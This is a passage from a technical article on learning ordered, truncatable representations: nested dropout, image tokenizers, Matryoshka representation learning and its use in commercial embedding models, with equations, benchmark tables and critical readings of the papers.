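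A second experiment used synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions and codes of 2 to 500 latents, and counted the passes over the data needed to bring the score down to 0.3. This target is loose, since it allows every column to be about 33° off. Even so, both schemes scaled poorly with code length under momentum, and with Adam both failed to reach the target within 50,000 passes when the code was long. Sparse dictionaries have thousands of latents. Sparsity changes the loss, so these bounds don't apply to them directly, but an optimum that is correct in theory may be just as hard to reach in training.

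### Rotating the latents directly

The slowness comes from the losses, not from the problem itself. Bao and colleagues showed this with a modified update, the rotation augmented gradient, which adds a small rotation of the latents to each ordinary gradient step. Principal components are uncorrelated, so if two latents in the right subspace are correlated, they are still mixed. For two latents with encoder weights w₁ and w₂, covariance c and step size α, the extra term is

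$$w_1\leftarrow w_1+\tfrac{\alpha c}{2}\,w_2,\qquad w_2\leftarrow w_2-\tfrac{\alpha c}{2}\,w_1$$

and the decoder columns rotate in the same way. In the example with variances 4 and 1, latents at 45° to the axes have a covariance of −1.5. With α = 0.1, one update turns them by about 4°, moving the first latent towards the long axis.

Because the encoder and decoder turn together, the rotation leaves the reconstruction unchanged to first order. Its speed near the solution depends on the smallest gap between variances, but no longer on the gap in survival probabilities, the second small factor. The update closely resembles Sanger's 1989 rule, with an extra term that preserves the reconstruction. In the experiments, it aligned the latents faster than the two ordering losses under momentum and scaled better to long codes. However, it isn't the gradient of any loss and doesn't combine directly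 with Adam.

A linear network doesn't need the second stage. Elad Plaut described in 2018 how to recover the principal components from the weights of a trained linear autoencoder. The 2019 analysis by Kunin and colleagues leads to a simple method of training with equal penalties and then taking the singular value decomposition of the decoder. This works because an equal penalty shrinks low-variance components more, so the decoder's singular values preserve the order. Oftadeh and colleagues showed in 2020 that the nested loss has no bad local minima, so training won't get stuck at a wrong answer, but it can still converge slowly.

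This shortcut doesn't work for deep networks. A nonlinear decoder can amplify a latent with tiny variance or ignore one with large variance, so the latents' correlations and variances don't show which ones matter most.

### Normalizing flows: an order with a price

A normalizing flow is a network that turns each data point into an equally long list of latents and can turn the latents back into the data point exactly. Training makes the latents follow a standard normal distribution, which lets the flow compute the probability density of any data point. That distribution is the same after any rotation, so a flow's latents, like a linear autoencoder's, can be rotated without making the fit to the data worse.

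Bekasov and Murray (2020), in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, used nested dropout to remove it. They added a second term to the usual likelihood loss. To compute this term, they ran the data point through the flow, set all latents after a random cut-off to zero, ran the flow backwards, and measured the squared error of the reconstruction.

The first test used a linear flow on three-dimensional data with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. PCA leaves an error of 0.037 per coordinate with one component and 0.003 with two. The ordinary flow left errors of 0.321 with one latent and 0.240 with two. With nested dropout, it matched PCA in both cases and its likelihood did not change. A second way of parameterising the same linear map did slightly worse with two latents (0.008) and varied between runs, because it included a random permutation that training couldn't alter.

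They then trained a deep flow with 1,024 latents on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Its architecture already imposed a rough order, since a quarter of the latents passed through more layers than the rest and carried most of the overall content. Nested dropout greatly improved reconstructions from fewer than about 250 latents. Samples that used two latents were blurry, generic items of clothing, and using more latents made them sharper.

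This time, ordering the code lowered the likelihood by about 4%, although samples from the two flows looked equally good. The 4% is only a rough figure, because the likelihood varied between settings for reasons Bekasov and Murray could not fully explain. A heavier weight on the reconstruction term improved the short codes further. Training must also run the flow in both directions at every step, which roughly doubles the computation.

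### What the first image tokens encode

Most image tokenizers before the variable-length ones described earlier produced a grid with one token for each image patch. *One-D-Piece* (2025) had to abandon the grid because a grid can't be shortened by dropping tokens from the end. Like several later tokenizers, it instead uses register tokens, which are learned vectors that the encoder processes together with the image patches. Only the outputs for the register tokens go into the code.

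*FlexTok*, from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, turns a 256 × 256 image into at most 256 register tokens. Each token has one of 64,000 possible values, which takes about 16 bits to store, so the full code is roughly 500 bytes. During encoding, a token can use information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. Nested dropout then removes tokens from the end of the sequence. The decoder is an image generator that starts from random noise and produces a picture consistent with the remaining tokens, filling in whatever they don't specify.

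The first tokens describe the general subject, such as a grey bird, a mountain scene or people in colourful clothes. Fewer than 16 tokens capture most of the content and layout, while details such as the position and clothing of each person take many more. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) decoded single values of the first token alone, nine times each with different random noise. The nine pictures for each value differed but showed the same kind of thing, such as plants, bags, food or furniture.

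This order suits generators that produce an image one token at a time, because they can stop early. In *FlexTok*'s tests, about 16 tokens were enough to match a simple class label, and the prompt "a red apple" needed 4 to 16. Detailed prompts benefited from using all 256.

### Quality against code length

A picture can look real without resembling the original, so quality needs two measures. Pixel error compares each reconstruction with its source. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of a set of reconstructions with those of real images, and lower is better. The *FlexTok* researchers used both to test different cut-off schedules on small versions of the model:

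| Cut-offs during training | Pixel error with 4 / 32 / 256 tokens | FID with 4 / 32 / 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (always all 256) | – / – / 0.080 | – / – / 3.3 |
| All lengths, equally often | 0.268 / 0.148 / 0.080 | 20.0 / 6.5 / 4.0 |
| Powers of two, equally often | 0.209 / 0.159 / 0.088 | 10.4 / 8.1 / 7.2 |
| All lengths, rounded up to a power of two | 0.225 / 0.149 / 0.079 | 30.2 / 6.8 / 3.5 |

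No schedule here is best at every length, whereas the PCA solution is in the linear case. Drawing powers of two equally often puts a third of the training on codes of four tokens or fewer, and gives the best short codes and the worst long ones. The other two schedules put under 2% of training there. For the same amount of training, then, the schedule determines which lengths do worse. Part of the difference may come from too little training at some lengths, which longer training could fix, so the table doesn't prove that the best codes of different lengths conflict.

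FID also makes short codes look better than they are when the decoder can invent detail. The larger *FlexTok* models produced plausible images from a single token. *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?* used a decoder that reconstructs the image directly, without generating from noise. Its FID was 345 with one register token, 78 with eight, 7.8 with 16, 3.7 with 32 and 1.3 with all 256. Pixel error fell from 0.230 with one token to 0.112 with 32 and 0.074 with 256, so three quarters of the improvement came within the first 32 tokens.

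The same comparison tested what individual tokens do by replacing one at a time with a random value. Many register tokens affected only a small region of the image, although the design did not tie them to a location. Many late tokens had almost no effect. By contrast, a late principal component is usually a fine pattern spread over the whole image. The tokenizers have diminishing returns like PCA, but their tokens represent different things from principal components.

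### A claimed guarantee

*"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images* makes a stronger claim, that its tokenizer, Semanticist, has a "provable PCA-like structure". Semanticist's decoder predicts the noise in a corrupted image, and a token's contribution is the change in that prediction when the token becomes available. The appendix gives an argument that these contributions are uncorrelated and that their variances decrease.

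The first property holds for any sequence of tokens if the decoder is ideal. The best prediction under squared error is the average over everything consistent with the known tokens, and the changes to that average as more tokens become known are always uncorrelated. The property therefore can't be used to identify one set of tokens as the principal ones.

The only argument for the second property is one line asserting that training forces each token to explain as much of the remaining variance as possible. The argument doesn't hold in general. For example, two binary tokens can code four equally likely points at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, each at distance 1 from the centre. With no tokens, the squared error is 1. The best first token splits the points into two pairs, which lowers the error to 2/3. The second identifies the point, which lowers the error to 0. The second token removes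 twice as much error as the first, even though this code is optimal at both lengths. Semanticist's tokens are continuous, which may help, but the argument doesn't use that fact.

The evidence for the order is therefore empirical, and it is good. Variance is concentrated in the earliest tokens, and in a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a simple linear classifier identified the object best from the first few tokens.

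### The cost of crowding the front

Nested dropout can put too much into the early tokens. In *Improving Flexible Image Tokenizers for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used nested dropout to fine-tune an existing tokenizer with a fixed length of 256 tokens, then trained image generators on the tokens. The FID of the generated images worsened from 4.69 with the fixed-length tokenizer to 5.4 with cut-offs at every multiple of 32, and to 6.1 with cut-offs only at 32, 64, 128 and 256. With cut-offs at every multiple of 32, images from 256 tokens were worse than images from 160.

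Their remedy was to add 224 spare tokens at the end during training and discard them afterwards. This raises the probability that the last block of 32 real tokens survives a draw from 1/8 to 8/15, so the late tokens get much more training. But it also shrinks the difference in survival probability between neighbouring blocks from 1/8 to 1/15. In the linear case, that difference drives the latents into order, so the remedy weakens the pressure towards order while making better use of the late tokens. Together with an extra loss that ties early tokens to the features of a pretrained vision model, it made generation improve steadily with length.

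*End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026) made a similar compromise, applying nested dropout only half the time in its final version. Applying it at every step made the tokens easier for the generator to predict, but it also made reconstructions worse, which slightly worsened the generated images.

Among other recent tokenizers, *OAT* (2026) extends the method to sequences of actions and *ZipTok3D* (2026) extends it to three-dimensional shapes. *Soft Tail-dropping for Adaptive Visual Tokenization* (2026) starts from random truncation and then learns how many tokens each image needs, so more complex images get longer codes.

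## Matryoshka representation learning, 2022

Nested dropout orders a code by training every prefix to reconstruct the input. Search and classification systems need embeddings that put similar items close together or keep different classes apart, and they rarely need a reconstruction. In 2014, Rippel and colleagues were optimistic about combining nested dropout with supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, but left it for future work. In *Matryoshka Representations for Adaptive Deployment*, Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) used labels and matched pairs to train embeddings that still worked after truncation. Commercial embedding models later adopted their method, Matryoshka representation learning (MRL).

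Matryoshka representation learning was meant to reduce the computation needed for search. ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, needs about 4 billion operations to turn an image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Comparing that embedding with those of 1.3 million stored images takes another 2.6 billion, and this number grows with the size of the collection and the length of the embedding. An engineer who wanted shorter embeddings could train a separate network for each length, but would then have to process and store the whole collection again for each one. Compressing the embeddings after training avoids this but loses a lot of accuracy at short lengths.

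### Nine losses on one embedding

MRL training works like this:

1. Choose the prefix sizes by halving the full size until the prefix is too short to be useful. For ResNet50 the sizes are 2,048, 1,024, 512 and so on down to 8, which makes nine.
2. Compute the full embedding of a training image once.
3. Give each prefix to its own linear classifier, which assigns a probability to every class.
4. Add up the nine classification losses, and adjust the network and all nine classifiers to reduce the total.

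Write F(x) for the embedding of image x, y for its correct label, 𝓜 for the set of sizes, and W⁽ᵐ⁾ for the classifier of size m, a matrix with one row per class and m columns. Over N training images, the objective is

$$\min_{F,\,W}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} c_m\,\mathcal{L}\big(W^{(m)}F(x_i)_{1:m};\,y_i\big)$$

The loss 𝓛 is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The weights c_m determine the relative importance of the sizes, and Kusupati and colleagues set them all to 1 in the main experiments.

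The nine classifiers have about 4.1 million weights for 1,000 classes, compared with 2 million for an ordinary classifier. A variant called MRL-E (for "efficient") avoids the extra weights by using a single full-size classifier W. The prefix of size m uses the first m columns of W, so a class's score is a running sum, and each longer prefix adds terms to it. The reduction in weights matters when there are millions of classes. MRL-E is also the natural form for language models such as BERT, which are trained to fill in missing words, because they already use one matrix both to convert input words to vectors and to predict the missing words.

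The same recipe works for contrastive training, which uses matching pairs such as a photograph and its caption. It pulls the two embeddings of a pair together and pushes those of unrelated items apart. MRL truncates both embeddings to each size and adds up the losses. Such models usually scale every embedding to length one, and Kusupati and colleagues found that each prefix needs its own scaling for the best results. *X-Embedding* (2026), which describes a model for searching patents, writes this out for an encoder output h(x):

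$$z_m(x)=\frac{h(x)_{1:m}}{\lVert h(x)_{1:m}\rVert}$$

For example, suppose a query and document A both have the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), and document B has (0.8, 0.6, 0). Similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.48. Keeping only the first two numbers, without rescaling, lowers A's score to 0.36 and leaves B's at 0.48, so B outranks an exact match. If each prefix is rescaled to length one, A scores 1 again and B scores 0.8.

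### How MRL differs from nested dropout

| | Nested dropout, 2014 | MRL, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes in one training step | One per example, drawn at random | All the chosen sizes |
| Sizes trained | Every length up to k | About log d of them (9 for d = 2,048) |
| Weight on each size | Falls geometrically with length | Equal |
| Task | Reconstruction | Any loss, such as classification or matching pairs |
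| Output weights | One shared decoder | One classifier per size, or a shared one in MRL-E |

The choice between summing the losses and drawing one size at random matters least. If nested dropout drew its cut-off uniformly from the same nine sizes and used the same output weights, its average loss would be one ninth of the MRL loss. Computing the full sum takes a lot of computation for a deep autoencoder, but it is practical in MRL because the network runs once and each extra prefix needs only a linear classifier.

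Using a few widely spaced sizes avoids the roughly 2.1 billion weights that separate classifiers for all 2,048 prefixes would need. It also solves the problem of late latents rarely being trained. Latents 1 to 8 contribute to all nine losses, latents 9 to 16 to eight, and latents 1,025 to 2,048 to one, but every latent is trained at every step.

Kusupati and colleagues credit Rippel, Gelbart and Adams with learning nested representations in autoencoders. They say their own formulation differs by training on about log d sizes instead of d, and argue that this makes the method feasible at web scale because the sizes in between also work.

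The NeurIPS conference reviewed the paper under its published title, *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022). One of the four reviewers found the idea interesting but thought it had too little technical novelty and was a merely empirical contribution. Kusupati and colleagues replied that they knew of no other work in which nested representations had a significant impact on retrieval and classification metrics. Rippel and colleagues had already searched a million images with ordered codes, but they gave no accuracy scores, so the reply is right if "metrics" is read strictly. The reviewer raised the score to a borderline accept, and the conference accepted the paper.

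### Against separately trained networks

The main experiment used ImageNet-1K, with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Kusupati and colleagues compared one MRL network with several alternatives:

- ResNet50 networks trained separately, one for each embedding size.
- An ordinary ResNet50 whose final classifier they compressed with a singular value decomposition (SVD).
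- A new linear classifier trained on randomly chosen latents of the ordinary network.
- A slimmable network, which can run at a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its width.

The table gives the percentage of validation images classified correctly:

| Latents | Separate networks | MRL | MRL-E | SVD | Random latents | Slimmable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 56.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
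| 16 | 72.9 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 48.1 | 49.5 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 38.4 |
| 512 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| 2,048 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | – | 76.9 | 76.3 |

The MRL network did at least as well as the separate networks at every size up to 1,024 and was 0.07 points behind at full size, so one network can replace nine. The small wins are weaker evidence that nesting improves the short embeddings. Kusupati and colleagues trained each network only once because of the expense, and all the MRL scores come from the same network, so one lucky training run could have raised them all. The researchers suggested to reviewers that early latents benefit from the gradients of all the longer prefixes, but did not test this.

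The slimmable network is a poor comparison at small sizes because its narrowest trained width corresponds to 512 latents. An ordinary ResNet50 spreads information so evenly across its 2,048 latents that keeping a random 512 loses only two points.

A fairer test of SVD applies it to the ordinary network's embeddings, which is close to running PCA after training, and labels each validation image with the class of the nearest training image. With 8 latents, SVD scored 19% against 62% for MRL, and with 64 it scored 67% against 70%. From 256 latents upwards, SVD was slightly ahead, with 71.2% against 70.9% at 1,024. (The caption of the paper's chart for this test puts MRL ahead of every baseline at every size, but the paper's table contradicts it.) Nested training therefore helps mostly with short prefixes. Anyone who wants to shorten an embedding only to an eighth of its length could use SVD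 on a network they already have.

SVD does badly at 8 latents because it can only pick directions from a fixed embedding, whereas MRL changes the network that produces the embedding. A fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation. Kusupati and colleagues added the MRL losses to an ordinary trained network. When they trained only the classifiers, the first 8 latents reached 5% accuracy, about the same as random latents. Training the last convolutional layer as well raised this to 36%, the last two layers to 55%, and the whole final block to 60%. Training the entire network from scratch gave 67%.

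They also trained on much larger datasets, including ALIGN's 1.8 billion pairs of images and texts. Training separate small networks on these would have taken too much compute, so they used randomly chosen latents from an ordinary 768-latent embedding as the baseline. With 12 latents, ALIGN's accuracy in a nearest-neighbour test was 44% with MRL, up from 12% for the baseline. With all 768 latents, it was 67.9% with MRL and 68.0% without.

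Nesting more clearly reduced accuracy in two other tests. BERT models trained separately for each of seven sizes predicted missing words better than the MRL version at every size, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. When ALIGN classified ImageNet photographs by matching them to class names, the full MRL embedding scored 62.3%, against 66.4% for the baseline.

### Sizes between the trained ones

MRL embeddings also work at lengths that had no loss of their own. In the nearest-neighbour test, ResNet50 scored 62.2% with 8 latents, 65.9% with 12 (an untrained length) and 67.9% with 16. At the other intermediate lengths, accuracy was also between the scores of the neighbouring trained lengths, or very close to them. ALIGN showed the same pattern.

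The smooth rise in accuracy between trained sizes is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the latents within a gap are in order. If latents 9 to 16 were all equally informative, any four of them would provide a good part of the improvement from 8 to 16, and accuracy would rise just as smoothly. The paper doesn't report a test that could distinguish these cases, such as keeping latents 13 to 16 in place of 9 to 12 and checking whether accuracy falls.

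The spacing of the sizes strongly affects where the network puts information. In response to a reviewer, Kusupati and colleagues trained a network with evenly spaced sizes (8, 212, 416 and so on up to 2,048). With 16 latents it scored only 61.1%, nearly 7 points below the standard network, because no loss between 8 and 212 rewarded putting information early. With 2,048 latents it scored 71.4%, against 71.0% for the standard network. *FlexTok*'s cut-off schedules showed the same kind of trade-off between short and long codes.

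The weights c_m also affect accuracy, although in PCA they have no effect on the optimum. Doubling the weight on the 8-latent loss raised accuracy at that size from 66.6% to 69.5% and lowered it by at most 0.1 points at other sizes. Adding a tenth loss at 6 latents caused a larger drop, from 76.8% to 76.1% for the full embedding. These are again single runs, and some of the differences could come from unfinished training. Kusupati and colleagues told reviewers that MRL is generally a harder optimisation problem than ordinary training, and that this could explain the small drops in accuracy at full size.

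### Choosing a length for each image

Most images don't need a long embedding. In a related evaluation, the MRL network classified 67.5% of the validation images correctly with 8 latents. Another 8.8% needed 16 latents, 2.6% needed 32, and only 0.06% needed all 2,048. The network misclassified 18.5% at every size.

Adaptive classification takes advantage of this with a cascade. The system classifies an image from its first 8 latents and stops if the highest class probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it tries 16 latents, then 32, and so on. Kusupati and colleagues chose a threshold for each size using 10,000 validation images, tested the cascade on the other 40,000, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. It reached 76.3% accuracy with about 37 latents on average. A separately trained network needed 512 latents for about the same accuracy, which is the basis for the paper's figure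 of a 14 times smaller representation.

The cascade accounts for only part of that factor. The MRL network also reached 76.3% with a fixed prefix of 128 latents, so choosing the length for each image reduced the average by a factor of about 3.5. The average of 37 includes only the last prefix tried for each image. With separate classifiers, an image that stops at 32 latents has already gone through the classifiers for 8 and 16. Counting every attempt, Kusupati and colleagues put the average at 62 latents, an 8-fold reduction.

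The saving hardly matters for 1,000 classes, because a full-size classifier takes only about 2 million multiplications, while computing the embedding with ResNet50 takes 4 billion operations. The saving becomes worthwhile only with a very large number of classes.

A perfect rule for choosing the size would classify 81.5% of the images correctly, almost five points more than the full embedding, because some images are classified correctly at a small size and incorrectly at a larger one. Part of this gap is luck, since a perfect rule would gain a similar advantage from any nine classifiers that make different mistakes. But size does affect classes differently. Accuracy rose steadily with size for 244 of the 1,000 classes, and fell before it rose for 49. Across the separately trained networks, 950 classes showed no clear trend, so nesting at least makes the effect of size more regular.

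### Shortlist, then rerank

Search benefits more, because it takes more computation as the collection grows. Adaptive retrieval first compares a short prefix of the query's embedding with the same prefix of every stored embedding and keeps the 200 closest images. It then sorts those 200 by comparing full embeddings.

With a 16-latent prefix and 1.28 million stored images, the first step takes about 20.5 million operations and the second about 0.4 million. A single search with all 2,048 latents takes 2.6 billion, roughly 128 times as many as the first step. Kusupati and colleagues measured quality by mean average precision over the top ten results, which is higher when images of the query's class appear near the top. The two-step search scored 65.3% and the full search 65.2%.

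The paper reports that this was 14 times faster in practice. Both searches used HNSW, a graph-based index that finds near neighbours without checking every stored item, so there was much less work to save. The paper's timing table suggests a slightly smaller speed-up of about 11 times, with HNSW taking 2.05 seconds for 50,000 queries with 2,048 latents and 0.18 seconds with 16. With 8 latents, the ratio is 14.6. One reviewer noted that large systems usually save time by narrowing the search rather than by shortening the vectors. Kusupati and colleagues answered that the computation still grows with vector length after narrowing, and that the two savings combine.

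An index of 16-latent prefixes is also smaller, at 421 megabytes compared with 10.6 gigabytes, but the system still has to store the full embeddings for reranking.

Kusupati and colleagues also tried "funnel retrieval", which avoids having to choose the two sizes by halving the shortlist and doubling the prefix at each stage. Starting from 200 images found with 16 latents, it came within 0.1 points of the full search and used about as much compute as the two-step version.

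Short prefixes did much worse on unfamiliar material. ImageNet-4K, a second collection that Kusupati and colleagues put together, has 4.2 million images from 4,202 classes, none of them among the 1,000 in training. Precision was far lower at every size, and truncation reduced it by a larger proportion:

| Latents (no reranking) | Precision on training classes | Share of full | Precision on new classes | Share of full |
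|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56.7 | 87% | 5.3 | 31% |
| 64 | 64.7 | 99% | 13.4 | 78% |
| 2,048 | 65.2 | 100% | 17.2 | 100% |

A shortlist therefore needed 64 latents to match the full search, which reduced the speed-up to 32 times in theory and 6 times in practice. This is probably because the early latents hold whatever best separates the training classes, and distinctions that matter only for other classes come later or not at all. Results from a separate test are consistent with this explanation. Accuracy on rare, newly introduced classes rose from 6% with 64 latents to 13% with 2,048, while accuracy on common classes from training rose from 84% to 86%.

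### What the loss leaves undetermined

Kusupati and colleagues offered no theorem about the order or uniqueness of the latents. They marked theoretical results as not applicable in the conference's checklist, and told the sceptical reviewer that theory would be useful but is generally hard to derive in this area. The theorems on nested dropout don't cover standard MRL, because they assume reconstruction through a shared linear decoder and a positive probability for every prefix length, whereas standard MRL uses separate classifiers and only nine of 2,048 lengths. *SpecMRL* (2026) points out that MRL does not explicitly ensure that more informative features come first, although the name suggests that they do.

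The experiments support a coarse-to-fine order between prefixes. On sorting images into 30 broad groups, such as "insect" or "furniture", plus a category for everything else, 8 latents scored 86% and 2,048 scored 90%. On the 1,000 fine classes, the gap was ten points. However, separately trained small networks also lost less accuracy on the broad groups than on the fine classes, so this pattern comes at least partly from the small size and not from nesting. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) provides stronger evidence from later text-embedding models. It finds, using shuffled and reversed latents as controls, that the prefixes of three standard MRL models follow the levels of a taxonomy of concepts.

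The latents within a gap have no fixed order, as in nested dropout with skipped cut-offs. Swapping latents 1,025 and 2,048, for example, changes none of the nine losses.

Latents can also be mixed without changing the predictions. Take an embedding (a, b, c, d) with losses at sizes 2 and 4, and replace it by (a + b, a − b, c + a, d). The first classifier can recover a and b from the first two numbers, and the second can recover all four, so both can make the same predictions as before. With a shared classifier, as in MRL-E, replacing c with c + a no longer preserves both sets of predictions, because cancelling the extra a would alter the weights on the first two latents and so change the predictions from the shorter prefix. But a and b can still be mixed with each other, as can c and d.

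By the same reasoning, a matrix that mixes latents in the full-size case has 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, entries, and an ordinary classifier leaves all of them free. MRL with separate classifiers leaves about 2.8 million free, and MRL-E about 1.4 million. Weight penalties and the design of the network may rule out many of these mixtures in practice, though not a simple reordering of latents within a gap. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) distinguishes this spaced version of MRL from training at every prefix length. With a shared classifier and a loss at every length, only 2,048 entries would remain free, one scale factor per latent.

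## Truncatable embeddings in use, 2024 to 2026

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released two text-embedding models whose embeddings users could shorten by dropping numbers from the end. The release brought Matryoshka training into commercial search systems less than two years after Kusupati and colleagues described it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, links to the Kusupati paper for the technique.

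The table compares the two models with their predecessor, ada-002. The scores come from OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). MTEB is a collection of English tests, and MIRACL tests search in many languages. The costs assume 800 tokens a page, as the guide does.

| Model | Numbers per embedding | Trained for truncation | MTEB | MIRACL | Cost of embedding ten million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
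| text-embedding-ada-002 | 1,536 | No | 61.0 | 31.4 | $800 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | Yes | 62.3 | 44.0 | $160 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | Yes | 64.6 | 54.9 | $1,040 |

OpenAI's main example was that the first 256 numbers from text-embedding-3-large beat all 1,536 from ada-002 on MTEB. Part of that advantage comes from the newer model being better at full length, where it scored 64.6 to ada-002's 61.0. The comparison therefore shows only that cutting the newer embedding to a twelfth of its length lowers its score by less than 3.6 points.

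Nomic, Jina AI, Voyage AI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team released their own truncatable models in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has kept the same two models. Its *Embeddings FAQ* still listed them as the newest in July 2026, and in August the page for *text-embedding-3-large* still listed that model as the most capable.

Embeddings from different models are generally not comparable, so customers whose model is withdrawn have to embed their whole collection again. In 2026 OpenAI mistakenly told customers that it would deprecate text-embedding-3-small later that year, then sent a correction. In the OpenAI forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, one customer had already described the model as critical to a project.

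Cohere's *Embed 5*, released on 30 September 2026, combines Matryoshka embeddings with lower-precision numbers to reduce storage. Its two versions, Pro and Fast, share one embedding space, so a company can index its documents with Pro and process queries with the cheaper Fast. A week later, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) introduced an open Google model that handles other media as well as text. It succeeds a truncatable text model from 2025. Google published the technical report in November (*Read the EmbeddingGemma 2 technical report*, 2026).

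Truncating an embedding doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the model that produces it. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes a family of open models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, released on 1 December. To reduce that compute, the developers used pruning, which removes parts of a network, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one.

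### Cutting, rescaling and storing

To use a shorter embedding, a developer does the following:

1. Run the text through the model to get the full embedding.
2. Keep the first m numbers, for example 256.
3. Divide them by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that the shortened vector has length one.
4. Add the result to the search index, and treat every query in the same way with the same m.

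OpenAI's service does the second and third steps itself if the developer specifies a size. The guide recommends specifying a size, and gives code for people who already have full embeddings. For example, a developer whose database accepts at most 1,024 numbers per vector can still use text-embedding-3-large by requesting that size.

Without rescaling, the wrong document can come first, as in the earlier example with documents A and B. Rescaling also makes the choice of distance measure unimportant. For two vectors a and b of length one,

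$$\|a-b\|^2=2-2\,a\cdot b$$

so sorting by smallest distance gives the same order as sorting by largest similarity.

Ten million vectors of 3,072 four-byte numbers take 10,000,000 × 3,072 × 4 bytes of storage, or about 123 GB. Truncated to 256 numbers each, they take about 10 GB. The next table also shows the effect of lower precision. Its sizes are in gigabytes and exclude the extra space that a search index needs.

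| Numbers kept | Four bytes each | One byte each | One bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 122.9 | 30.7 | 3.8 |
| 1,024 | 41.0 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| 512 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 256 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Lowering the precision of each number can be combined with truncation or used instead of it. An embedding of 1,024 one-byte numbers takes the same space as one of 256 four-byte numbers. Which gives better search results depends on the model, so it makes sense to test both when the storage budget is fixed.

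Truncating embeddings does not reduce the price of computing them, because OpenAI charges by the length of the input text, so it makes sense to keep the full embeddings in cheap storage. A developer can later truncate them to another size or use them to rerank a shortlist, whereas lengthening a truncated embedding requires running the model again.

### LinkedIn's feed and patent search

LinkedIn's feed includes posts from outside a member's own network. A retrieval system first narrows hundreds of millions of posts to one or two thousand, and a slower model then ranks those. Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, describe a new retrieval system based on Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version on 5 million pairs of a member and a post, so that it produces an embedding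 of 3,072 numbers for each member and each post. They used a contrastive loss averaged over several prefix sizes.

The index is stored in GPU memory, which is expensive. At four bytes per number, 100 million full embeddings take 1.2 TB. Keeping only the first 512 numbers of each reduces this to 205 GB.

To measure quality, Ramanujam and colleagues treated the final ranking model as the correct answer and calculated what share of its top posts the embeddings also placed in their top ten:

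| Numbers kept | Recall |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.4242 |
| 2,048 | 0.4248 |
| 1,024 | 0.4237 |
| 512 | 0.4225 |
| 50 | 0.3716 |

Cutting the embedding to a sixth of its length lost 0.4% of the recall, and cutting it to 50 numbers lost 12%. Training with the nested losses did not lower the full-size score compared with a model trained without them, which scored 0.4238.

LinkedIn then ran an A/B test of the new retrieval system against the existing one. Revenue rose by 0.8%, and the number of members interacting with posts each day rose by 0.2%. Among members with few connections, revenue rose by 3.3%. These gains come from replacing the old retrieval system with a language model. The model in this test used all 3,072 numbers, and Ramanujam and colleagues were still working on shorter embeddings when they wrote the paper.

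The patent-search model *X-Embedding* relies much more heavily on truncation. Patsnap, a patent-data company, trained it at just two sizes, 64 and 1,024, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The task is to find earlier patents that an examiner cited as enough on their own to cast doubt on an invention's novelty or inventiveness. At 64 numbers per patent, the test collection's 300,000 embeddings would fit into 77 megabytes.

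A model trained on patents, starting from the general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, returned at least one of the cited patents in the first 100 results for 89.1% of queries when its embeddings were cut to 64 numbers. This is an average over languages, technical fields and the parts of the patent used as the query. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B itself scored 67.8% at the same length. Training on patents probably explains most of the gap, since a RoBERTa model trained on 200 million patents reached 85.4% with its embeddings cut from 768 numbers to 64.

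These scores give little evidence of how much truncation hurts performance or how much nested training helps, because the Patsnap team tested every model only at 64 numbers and trained no version without the nested loss. The team also trained each model only once and tested it offline, not with patent examiners at work.

### How much the training adds

Ordinary embeddings also work well after a good deal of truncation, so a truncated embedding that works well is not in itself evidence for Matryoshka training. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings Has Minimal Impact on Retrieval and Classification Tasks* (Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six text encoders on 26 tasks and found that removing a random half of the dimensions generally lowered performance by less than 10%.

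One reason is that the similarity between two embeddings is a sum of many small terms. A random half of the terms gives a good estimate of the whole sum, in the same way that an opinion poll estimates the views of a population. If all d latents contribute about equally and independently, the typical error of an estimate from m random latents is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\Big(1-\frac{m}{d}\Big)}$$

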